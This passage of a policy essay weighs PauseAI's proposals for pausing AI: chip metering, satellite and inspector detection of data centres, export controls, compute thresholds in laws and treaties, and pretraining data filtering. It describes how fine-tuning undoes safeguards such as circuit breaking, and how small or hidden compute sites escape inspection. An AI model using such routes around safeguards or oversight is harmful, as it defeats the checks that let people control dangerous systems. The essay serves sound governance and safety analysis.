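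*Customer checks* apply to customers who rent chips instead of buying them. Cloud providers would verify who their large customers are, who owns them and what they want the compute for. They could also add up the chip-hours each customer uses and flag any total approaching a legal limit, without looking at the customer's code or data. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to propose a rule requiring American providers to verify the identity of foreign customers, but the department had not finalised it when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The main weakness of these checks is that a customer can use several providers, or one in another country, and a company with its own data centre doesn't need a provider.

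Providers can learn more from data they already collect for billing. In tests that Ansari describes, a classifier used signals such as power consumption and network traffic to identify AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. Nobody has systematically tested the method on customers who are trying to fool it.

*On-chip metering*, the most ambitious of these tools, would make the chip count its own operations, and the chip could stop at a limit. One design scatters thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block has a usage allowance that runs down as the chip works, and the chip fails unless an authority renews the allowance. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Another design puts a separate processor in a tamper-proof case to monitor everything that enters and leaves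 the AI chip. This design is easier to protect, but nobody knows how much it would slow the chip down. The cheapest option is to use the performance counters already on the H100, but Nvidia built them for debugging, and Ansari judges them the weakest of the three against deliberate cheating.

A government with a specialised laboratory and enough time can defeat any meter. Ansari argues that meters don't have to withstand such an attack, because a training run needs thousands of chips and attacking them one by one is impractical. Meters would be secure enough if tampering cost ordinary companies more than compliance and if a state's tampering left traces that inspectors could find later. A hidden flaw that a state inserted during design or manufacture would be more serious, because it would affect a whole production run.

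### The tools a treaty would need

A country that regulates its own companies can already do a lot with billing records, customer checks and licences. Even so, the American, European and British rules that Ansari examined all relied on developers to report their compute honestly. Rivals who don't trust each other need better proof, and much of the technology for that doesn't exist. Ansari names six mechanisms as the core of a system for verifying a multilateral treaty:

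| Mechanism | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Physical inspection of data centres and chip factories | Deployable now |
| Control of chip-making equipment and factories | Partly deployable now; full control of production is near-term |
| On-chip metering | Needs research |
| Cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model | Needs research |
| A separate "guarantee processor" that records what a chip does | Needs research |
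| Off-switches inside the chip | Needs research |

Four of the six have no working prototype. Ansari relies on estimates of 18 months to four years for development and another four years until enough of the world's chips have the new features. A programme that began in 2026 would finish between about 2032 and 2034. The few countries and companies that could impose such features may lose their dominance of the market by around 2032 on a pessimistic view, or 2036 on an optimistic one. The ratings are one author's reading of published work, and the dates for this loss of dominance are even rougher, but the mismatch between the two timelines is hard to dispute.

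The mismatch may not rule out a treaty. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a verification system that relies mostly on ordinary physical means. Owners would move their AI chips into facilities watched by inspectors and cameras, and inspectors would have the chips switched off if they could not establish what the chips were doing. Metering and cryptographic proofs would let permitted work continue with fewer inspectors and less exposure of commercial secrets. On this view, the missing technology mainly determines how expensive and intrusive a treaty would be. Those factors would strongly affect whether anyone signs it, but the US and China could start inspecting each other's data centres before a tamper-proof chip is ready.

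### Is there anything to inspect?

Steven Koonin, a former under secretary for science at the US Department of Energy, thinks the comparison with arms control is mistaken. In *Regulating AI Development* (Koonin 2026), he ranks technologies by how easily outsiders can detect them. Nuclear weapons need enrichment plants, reactors and special materials, which satellites, seismic sensors and inspectors can find. Biological weapons are harder to detect, but companies that synthesise DNA can screen their orders, and large trials need human or animal subjects. AI is the hardest to detect. The chips are on general sale, and for a determined developer, he writes, "a credit card and a cloud account will suffice". A data centre for language models differs only in degree from one for weather forecasts, and anyone can copy a finished model in seconds.

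Koonin combines claims about finished models, published knowledge and training. He is largely right about the first two, but whether he is right about training depends on its scale. His example is a model with 70 billion parameters trained on a rented cluster, a job he says nobody could tell apart from a weather forecast. PauseAI's ban would begin at 14 times as many parameters. The classifier's 95% accuracy also suggests that a cloud provider often could tell the difference, at least if the customer is not trying to hide the training.

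Koopmanschap and Barten ask at what size a collection of chips escapes detection. They start from the principle that any collection large enough to be used to break an agreement must be under control, which they divide into three tasks. Inspectors must prevent monitored chips from being used to break the rules, make sure that newly made chips go to monitored sites, and find existing chips that nobody has declared.

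Monitoring chips and tracking new ones would likely remain possible even if the agreement applied to small amounts of compute. Inspectors check each chip individually, and in the worst case they can cut the power or the signatories can stop production. Finding undeclared chips is the task most likely to fail, since smaller sites are harder to tell apart from other buildings.

Satellites can mostly find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, the power that roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents need. A data centre drawing that much power has much larger cooling equipment than other buildings of its size. In the analysis behind this figure, an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below it, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents has cooling equipment like that of a hospital or hotel, and one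 with 100 fits in a 12-metre container.

Electricity records similarly become less useful for identifying smaller data centres. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at 335 to 1,325 worldwide, probably an undercount, and the number above 0.1 megawatts at 10,000 to 30,000. Millions of ordinary businesses use about as much power as the smallest of these. Even at 10 megawatts, a steady load could come from a cryptocurrency mine or a paper mill. Inspectors therefore still have to go inside the sites that remote detection identifies. An international inspectorate could manage about a thousand sites, but probably not 30,000.

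All of this assumes that nobody is hiding the site. If somebody is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out undetected sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think hiding 100,000 would be difficult. Whistleblowers and intelligence services might find some of these sites. Intelligence services might also detect sites smaller than 10,000, since that figure rests on a single analysis of public data. Koonin's claim that there is "nothing to inspect" is therefore wrong for the largest data centres and becomes more accurate as they get smaller.

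### How much training fits in a hidden site

Whether the detection limit is good enough depends on what a developer can train below it. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at full speed, and a large training run can realistically use 40% of that. At that rate, 10,000 H100s perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, more than three times PauseAI's limit of 10²⁵. A site with 1,000 H100s, which is hard to detect, passes 10²⁴ FLOP after about 29 days and 10²⁵ after about 290.

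Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international agreements, of which four state an amount of training compute that nobody may exceed. One sets the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP and two set it at 10²⁷. The fourth, which PauseAI's founder Joep Meindertsma co-wrote, sets it at 10²⁵. On the same assumptions as before, these limits correspond to very different sites:

| Limit on training (FLOP) | H100s needed to reach it in 100 days | H100s needed to reach it in a year |
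|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 290 | 80 |
| 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 790 |
| 10²⁷ | 290,000 | 79,000 |

A stricter limit is harder to enforce. To break a limit of 10²⁷ within a year, a developer needs a site that would be difficult to hide even with some effort, whereas a container of chips is enough to break a limit of 10²⁴. PauseAI's limit of 10²⁵ falls in the range where satellites would probably miss the site, so enforcing it would depend much more on declarations, sales records and informants. But the limit of 10²⁷ permits models trained with up to a hundred times as much compute as PauseAI would allow, and those models may already be too dangerous.

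Tracking new chips would ease this problem over time. If every new chip goes to a monitored site, the hidden stock cannot grow and will shrink as old chips fail, so inspectors have to find it only once. Koopmanschap and Barten very roughly estimate that a million existing chips might remain unaccounted for after a serious search. If all of them were as fast as an H100 and were gathered in one place, they could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in a month. Such a site would be hard to hide, but the existing stock is still large enough to matter.

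Developers also may not need one big site. Ansari cites experiments in which start-ups trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. It is unclear whether distributed training can keep up with frontier training. If it can, several small sites could replace a large one, and the detection limit for a single building would provide much less protection than it appears to.

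### Export controls as a test

The American controls on chip sales to China are the closest thing to a real trial of level 4. The US restricted exports of advanced AI chips in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. The controls are meant to preserve an American lead, and American laboratories can still buy the chips that China can't. They therefore provide evidence of how well a powerful government can keep chips from a determined buyer, but little evidence of whether fewer chips make the world safer.

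By 2026 the US had loosened its rules for China in one respect, allowing case-by-case sales of Nvidia's H200, a more powerful relative of the H100 (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). According to *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (Technopolis News, 2026), President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had arranged for the chips to pass through the US so that the government could collect a 25% tariff. The policy had little effect at first. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

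That changed within months, which shows that the barrier's strictness depended on the officials who ran it. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Kessler had pressed his staff to approve sales faster. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in a single quarter before it stopped shipping them in November.

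Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad. On 16 November the Commerce Department began to close this loophole with a rule that requires licences for advanced AI chips going to overseas data centres that serve Chinese firms. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reported that the rule takes effect after 90 days. That is mid-February 2027, more than four years after the first controls. Limiting the distribution of chips, which PauseAI gives as an example, would leave the same loophole.

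Congress wants to go further. On 8 December a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which contains three measures on chips. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) names them:

- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months.
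- The Chip Security Act would require companies to track exported chips.
- The MATCH Act would press American allies to sell China less chip-making equipment.

The bill would also make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips, according to a former White House official quoted in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). He also said that lawmakers had softened the MATCH Act. The House could vote that week, but none of this was law by 9 December. Nvidia helped defeat a similar measure in 2025, with White House support. This time, questions about Huang's relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company under investigation for smuggling, gave the bills new momentum.

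The Chip Security Act is the most interesting of the three for an international agreement because it would put location checks into practice. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the act, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not comment. Foster's account fits Ansari's rating of software-based checks as near-term.

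But the act may not require such checks. The version that a House committee approved in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" and lets it choose among several kinds, including periodic audits. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a blogger who disclaims legal expertise, objects that audits only work if they are random or come at very short notice. Under the committee's text, the government could satisfy the law with a much weaker system than engineers know how to build.

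Evidence on smuggling is mixed. Ansari quotes a 2025 assessment that diversion is "relatively small and insignificant". On 8 December 2026 American prosecutors unsealed an indictment that makes this harder to believe. They accuse three men of conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of servers with Nvidia technology to China for Megaspeed and other customers. Faisal (2026), in *US Charges Three Men Over Alleged $2.5 Billion Nvidia Server Diversion*, reports that the servers allegedly included Blackwell chips, which the US has not allowed China to buy. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing, and no court has tested the charges. If they are true, the scheme was worth about as much as Nvidia's licensed sales to China in its latest quarter, although the comparison is rough because a server contains more than AI chips.

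The controls have not kept Chinese developers far behind. Ansari cites research that found Chinese models reach competitive performance within months of leading American releases. This was still roughly true in December 2026, when the best open-weight models were Chinese and trailed the leading American models by some months. Nobody knows how large the gap would have been without the controls. Chinese developers bought H200s legally, rented chips and probably used smuggled ones. Some also used distillation, which needs far less compute than training a comparable model from scratch.

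I think export controls did better at limiting the number of chips a buyer can obtain. Epoch AI attributes only 1.12 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips to China, though a public count is most likely to miss smuggled chips. A chip shortage therefore seems to have limited how much AI China can train and run more than it has limited the quality of its best models. The quality of the best model matters more to PauseAI, which worries about the single most dangerous model.

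Strict controls can also weaken the concentration they depend on. Ansari describes a game-theoretic model in which excessive restrictions speed up the growth of the rival's own chip industry, while lenient ones let evasion continue. Some experts consider China's manufacturing generations behind in important areas, while others think its newest chips are approaching recent Western designs. If China catches up, an American export ban will no longer deprive it of anything, and any further limits will need its agreement.

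### Algorithms have none of these properties

PauseAI's other example at level 4 is a ban on publishing new training architectures. An idea draws no power and leaves no shipping record, so a regulator can't detect it from outside. It can't be counted, it doesn't come from a few factories, and once published it is available to everyone. Sastry and colleagues point out that the inventors of the Transformer used about as much data and compute as earlier researchers had. Monitoring chips would therefore not have warned a government that an important advance was coming.

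A ban would also come late. Koonin lists the Transformer, the use of human feedback in training, and the laws that predict how performance grows with scale as public knowledge. Researchers in almost every country are working with it. PauseAI would restrict only new methods, so developers could still build very large models with the old ones. A laboratory forbidden to publish a discovery could still use it. To prevent that, a government would have to regulate research itself. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals. One of them, the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues (2025), would prohibit dangerous AI research by law, and two of the eight would monitor where AI researchers work.

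PauseAI's comparison with the ban on child sexual abuse images is not very helpful here, because a police officer can recognise a forbidden image by looking at it, whereas the danger of a new architecture may become clear only after somebody has trained a large model with it. A censor would therefore have to forbid whole areas of research on suspicion.

The best reason to restrict algorithms is that better ones undermine limits on chips. Suppose, as an invented example, that better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every year. A dangerous model that takes 10,000 chips today would then take 1,000 in about three years and four months, and inspectors would probably no longer find the site. If a publication ban slowed progress so that each halving took two years, the same drop would take about six years and eight months. On Ansari's timeline, that could be long enough to develop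 on-chip metering and install it widely. Even an imperfect ban might therefore help support chip controls. The case for a research ban depends on how much it would slow progress, which Koopmanschap and Barten leave open.

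## Training runs

A rule about training has to apply before there is a model to examine, so it needs some other sign that a run may be dangerous. Most lawmakers and campaigners use compute, because a developer has to plan it in advance to reserve enough chips. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) compares possible triggers by how early each can be measured. A developer can estimate training compute before the run, but it can test the model's abilities only afterwards and count users only after release. Those later measurements come too late to trigger duties about the training itself, such as rules on which data to use.

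### Counting compute in advance

The usual approximation for training compute is C = 6ND, where C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. For each token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice that, or 4 FLOP, for a total of 6.

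Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The run was almost four times as large as the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations but well below the 10²⁶ that American lawmakers prefer. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, N should be the number in use.

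The formula covers pretraining, the phase in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then train the model further, increasingly by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and the training program rewards good ones. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, this later phase took 10 to 20% of the training compute in 2025, up from roughly 1% when lawmakers first proposed thresholds. If a model's pretraining takes 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and later training makes up 20% of the total, the total is about 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The model then exceeds a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP only if the law counts the later phase.

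Ball and Ramakrishnan list harder cases: compute that another model used to write synthetic training data, a run that failed and had to restart from an earlier point, and a model that keeps learning after its release. Legislators can decide what to count in each case, but states may decide differently, and developers have an incentive to arrange their work to stay just below the threshold.

### Duties, licences and bans

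Legislators can attach different consequences to the same threshold. If they impose *duties*, a developer may go ahead as long as it reports specified information or takes specified precautions. If they require a *licence*, the developer has to wait for permission, so the run cannot start while the regulator is undecided. A *ban* prevents the run whatever evidence the developer offers.

The main laws mostly impose duties:

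| Law | Applies from | Trigger | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | August 2025 | 10²⁵ FLOP, above which the law presumes "systemic risk" | Test the model, reduce risks, protect it from theft, report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | 10²⁶ FLOP; more duties for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
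| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Large frontier developers, with over $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

The details for New York come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and those for Illinois from the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

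None of the four laws forbids a developer to start a run because of its size, but some apply before the model is finished. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ FLOP, which it may know from its plans. California's law covers a developer that has started a run and intends to pass 10²⁶ FLOP. The EU can order a company to withdraw a model from the European market, but that is a power over release. President Biden's executive order, since revoked, also relied on reporting, with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

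California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have gone further. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage, and let the attorney general seek damages if they didn't. But it would not have required developers to get permits.

Licences for training runs exist only as proposals. The campaign group ControlAI suggests requiring one for every run above 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers would have to submit plans for reducing risks and for shutting down a system that proved too dangerous. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes how existing duties could be expanded into a licensing system. Developers would first notify the government of planned runs, later submit a risk assessment, and eventually need approval, as is already required for rocket launches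 and certain biological experiments. He would make access to the best chips conditional on taking part.

The treaty proposals contain actual bans. Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison shows that most of them also have a lower threshold, above which a run is allowed but supervised. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, is one of these. In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes another, which would also limit how fast a finished system may run. The plan by Ananthi Al Ramiah, PauseAI's founder Joep Meindertsma and others states only a ban. The four plans would treat a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B very differently:

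| Proposal | Supervision above (FLOP) | Ban above (FLOP) | A run of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²² | 10²⁴ | Forbidden |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | None stated | 10²⁵ | Forbidden |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ | Allowed with oversight |
| Aguirre | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ | Allowed with oversight |

Scher and colleagues also limit the further training of an existing model to 10²³ FLOP. Otherwise a developer could improve an existing model with a run too small for the main ban to cover.

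A ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP is generous by 2024 standards, but it would still restrict developers. Belfield puts GPT-4's training run at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cites a forecast that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 200 times the ceiling, could be possible by 2030.

### How well compute tracks danger

No research shows that danger begins at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe SB 1047's threshold of 10²⁶ as a rough proxy that the bill's supporters chose to catch the generation of models after GPT-4. Any compute threshold becomes a worse proxy as methods improve. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of r each year, it falls tenfold in log 10 / log r years, which is 2.1 years when r is 3. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP in December 2026 would take 10²⁵ by early 2029.

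A treaty ceiling would have to fall just as fast to block the same abilities. At the threefold rate, a ceiling of 10²⁷ would have to drop to 10²⁵ within about 4.2 years, and by then inspectors would have trouble finding all the sites able to exceed it. Aguirre concedes in Keep the Future Human that his limits may need to be tightened or may stop being useful.

Belfield expects the thresholds that trigger duties to rise, so that they continue to cover only a few of the largest runs as compute gets cheaper. A threshold meant to catch a dangerous ability is supposed to fall instead, as the compute needed for that ability declines. If a legislator uses one number for both purposes, it will become increasingly wrong for at least one of them. Raising it with the frontier leaves increasingly capable models outside the rules, but if it follows the dangerous ability down, it will eventually cover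 many ordinary developers.

The threefold rate is an assumption, and the true rate is uncertain. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the compute needed for a given performance fell 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, the tenfold drop would take 2.5 years. In November 2026 OpenAI published the *pretraining loss* of 13 of its models, a measure of how badly each model predicts text it has not seen. The test text came from the company's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated for the evaluation group METR that the loss, on a logarithmic scale, fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

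Loss also falls when a developer uses more compute, so this does not mean that efficiency is improving seven times as fast. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, attributes much of the acceleration to OpenAI catching up. In this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, and in about March 2026 it applied two years of research at once and then trained larger models. The OpenAI data can't separate efficiency gains from the effect of added compute, so they don't yield a new value for r, but they do make it risky to fix a threshold for several years on the assumption that progress will stay smooth.

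Algorithmic progress may not have a single rate, because some methods help large runs much more than small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers, in which a new design might save only about 10% at 10²⁰ FLOP but make a run of 10²⁵ FLOP four times as efficient. If many improvements work like this, a developer restricted to small runs benefits less from progress than measurements at the frontier suggest. A ceiling would then remain effective somewhat longer than the simple formula implies.

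Improvements after pretraining add to the problem. Shortly after the veto of SB 1047, OpenAI released o1, which owed much of its ability to reinforcement learning and to longer reasoning before each answer. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the smaller o1-mini would almost certainly have fallen outside the bill, although it beat many frontier models at mathematics and programming. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's later o3 had about the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o but scored 149 on an index of capabilities, compared with 127 for GPT-4o. He attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning.

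These figures also complicate a recent proposal to replace compute with loss. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants laboratories to adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and to promise not to cross each limit until they are better at understanding and monitoring their models. Loss has one clear advantage over compute. As a commenter quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out, loss improves when methods do, so a developer cannot get around the limit by becoming more efficient.

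Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the idea and published his company's figures, but noted that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. According to Lorica's summary, Anthropic worries that laboratories held back by a limit on pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems, and would use the waiting time to find better ways to train. A limit on compute creates the same incentives unless it counts every phase of training, and even then laboratories would still have an incentive to find better ways to train.

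### A first filter, or a rule for companies

The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker criticized these rules early and thoroughly in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so fixed thresholds will probably fail to reduce risk. Bommasani and colleagues agree with much of this. They add that different kinds of model, such as text and image models, need very different amounts of compute, and that compute does not indicate how widely people will use a model. They conclude that lawmakers should not rely on training compute alone.

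However, they still see a use for training compute as an initial filter, because it is an easy way to find developers who may deserve a closer look. The EU's law works partly like this. The Commission can also consider a model's test results or number of business users, and a scientific panel can alert it to a dangerous model that falls below 10²⁵ FLOP.

This defence is convincing for duties but much less so for bans. If a filter wrongly flags a harmless model, the developer has to do some testing and paperwork, and that closer look corrects the mistake. A ban has no second step, so a harmless model it wrongly covers never gets built. Supporters of a ceiling have to argue instead that a single mistake could be fatal and that danger grows with scale.

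In their Carnegie Endowment proposal, Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest regulating companies instead of models. Their example law would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year or plans to in the current year. They compare AI to finance, where products change so quickly that American law often regulates the bank instead of each product. Drugs are different because they take years to develop, and a later factory error does not make earlier pills more dangerous.

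A rule for companies can cover dangers that do not come from any single model. A developer might let a spy steal a powerful training method or fail to vet employees who could sabotage its security. It might also run hundreds of small models that each fall below any threshold but together are more dangerous than one large model. For similar reasons, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for outside auditors to examine whole companies, including their security and how they make safety decisions.

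Ball and Ramakrishnan also explain why dangerous abilities should not themselves trigger regulation, even though they are what legislators care about. If they did, developers would have a reason not to look for them, and regulators currently depend on developers to find them.

A company could try to avoid the rule by splitting its spending among subsidiaries, but courts already know how to treat such groups as one business, and so few companies are at the frontier that the trick would be obvious. A more serious problem is that the rule covers only big spenders. If models well behind the frontier could help people build biological weapons, unregulated developers would also pose a serious risk. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to this. Bommasani and colleagues warn against general triggers such as a company's number of employees, and give the Chinese developer DeepSeek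 as an example of a small company with an influential model. A trigger based on AI spending is better than one based on number of employees, but it could still miss a developer that spends unusually little.

California combines the two approaches, using compute to identify frontier developers and revenue to decide which of them have heavier duties.

Rules that target companies are hard to place in PauseAI's ranking because a company is active at several stages at once. If a developer qualifies by its spending, regulators supervise it before it plans its next training run, during the run, and after the model's release. Such a rule can take effect as early as a rule about training, and sometimes earlier, without forbidding anything.

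### Proof of safety before training

PauseAI's examples for level 3 include requiring proof that a model will be safe before anyone may train it, perhaps a formal proof of alignment. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, also wants binding requirements that apply before training. Aguirre would require quantitative guarantees of safety and controllability before anyone develops the most capable systems. His practical reason, given in Keep the Future Human, is that there is enormous pressure to use a model once a developer has built it at great expense.

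A formal proof is a mathematical demonstration that a system has an exactly defined property. Engineers can prove things about a small program because they have the program and can write down what it is supposed to do. Before a training run, nobody has the weights that will determine how the model behaves, and nobody has an exact definition of safety for a system that people can ask to do almost anything. A developer could try to prove that every model its training method might produce will be safe, but that is harder than proving that one finished frontier model is safe, which nobody can do either. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that some of a model's abilities may be indeterminate until training ends.

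Regulators could ask for weaker evidence in the form of a *safety case*, a structured argument that an activity is acceptably safe. Nuclear power plant operators have to write them. Belfield suggests that a safety case for a training run could cover the model's expected abilities and risks, the protection of its weights, and the plans for testing it. Much of this concerns the developer rather than the model, so an inspector can check it before training starts. For example, Belfield reported in 2024 that no AI company had reached the third of RAND's five security levels, which would probably be enough to keep out criminal gangs and disloyal employees. A regulator could have refused every licence on that ground alone, without knowing anything about the models.

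Before a developer trains a model, evidence about the model itself has to come from smaller ones. The *Frontier AI Regulation Blueprint* describes a procedure in which a developer first trains a minimal model and has outsiders test it. If the testers find nothing alarming, the developer trains larger models step by step and submits intermediate versions (checkpoints) for further tests. If they do find something alarming, the developer stops and informs the regulator. Trial runs at a thousandth, a hundredth and a tenth of the final size add only about 11% to the compute, but they can miss an ability that appears during the last tenfold increase. Testing checkpoints of the final model reduces this risk, though by then a partly trained model already exists and somebody could steal it.

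Regulators can therefore realistically demand only good security and small-scale tests before the run, and supervision during it. No developer could provide actual proof of safety, so a law that required it would work as a ban until the science improved. PauseAI might well accept that, since its proposed pause is supposed to last until somebody knows how to build such systems safely. But legislators who expected careful developers to meet the requirement would end up with a ban they didn't intend.

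### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the data

PauseAI also suggests banning training data that teaches a model to hack or to make biological weapons. It would ban copyrighted data too, but mainly to slow developers down. Developers can already try removing the hacking and weapons data, whereas they cannot yet prove that a model is safe, and experiments have tested how well removal works.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one model on all the data and removed text related to biological threats for the others. A language model listed key terms from 24,453 documents on such subjects, and a strict filter deleted any document that contained at least two of these terms. This removed 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in a shorter final phase.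 In a milder version, a second program checked the flagged documents in the final phase and kept the harmless ones, which cut the share removed there to 5%. The checking used less than 1% as much compute as the training.

The researchers then tested the models on a multiple-choice exam about weapons-related biology that is fairly harmless in itself. A model could score 46% by always picking the longest answer, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that models could guess and wrote a second version that did not show the possible answers together. On the second version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not noticeably reduce their general knowledge outside biology.

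More importantly, the filtered models substantially resisted the researchers' attempt to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of the missing kind of text. The attempt ran for about 10,000 steps and took 17 hours on two chips, whereas safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. Even harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly undid *circuit breaking*, one of the best of these later safeguards, which scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects, but it did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

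Open-weight models provide some of the best evidence for PauseAI's view that earlier intervention is stronger. People who download one can remove a safeguard that the developer added at the end, but it is harder for them to add knowledge that the model never had.

The protection has clear limits, though. By the formula for training compute, the attack used only about 1/1,800 of the compute that went into the model, and O'Brien and colleagues say an attacker could easily afford more. They expect good data to be the bigger obstacle, since the exam and its training texts cost over $200,000 to produce. The filtered models could also use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, and they did well on the questions when given a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking helped against this, but no defence withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together. A model that can search the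 web may therefore find much of what the filter removed.

Filtering also seems to work for facts but not for behaviour. In other experiments, models trained without toxic text did not reliably become safer, and some became easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific knowledge comes from a few documents, whereas a tendency such as rudeness or obedience to harmful requests can emerge without any particular document. PauseAI worries most about an AI that pursues its own goals, and nobody knows which documents developers would have to delete to prevent this.

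It is unclear how the results carry over to frontier models. Each model in *Deep Ignorance* took about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP to train, roughly 1,700 times less than Llama 3.1 405B. A later experiment is encouraging because filtering had a greater effect on larger models. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. At 1.8 billion parameters, the largest size tested, this made training 7,000 times less efficient at teaching the unwanted subject. But these models were even smaller than the ones in *Deep Ignorance*.

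Specialised biological models may also behave differently. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) mentions earlier work on Evo 2, a DNA model whose developers left the genomes of certain viruses out of its training data. Fine-tuning on those genomes improved some of its dangerous abilities. Hacking knowledge is hard to filter out for a different reason, which is that the knowledge needed to attack a computer is closely tied to the knowledge needed to defend it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists this among the unsolved questions. It is also unknown whether a capable enough model could work out dangerous facts from harmless ones.

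A ban on dangerous data would be hard to enforce from outside. Inspectors can count chips and measure electricity, but Bommasani and colleagues point out that outsiders may be unable to find out even how much data a developer used. Several frontier developers had said by 2025 that they filtered their data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none gave precise details of what they removed or how they checked the result. A regulator would have to inspect the data itself, which developers guard closely, or test the finished model for the knowledge it was not supposed to have.

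## Harm between training and release

PauseAI's pipeline goes straight from training runs to release, with no stage for a trained model that nobody outside the developer can use yet. The gap is odd because PauseAI's main objection to relying on release rules concerns such models. It warns that these rules still allow "accidents at AI labs", including leaks and the creation of rogue AI, and proposes going up a level and preventing the training run. Level 2 includes red-teaming models before release, but none of PauseAI's examples covers how a developer must store a trained model, contain it during tests or use it internally.

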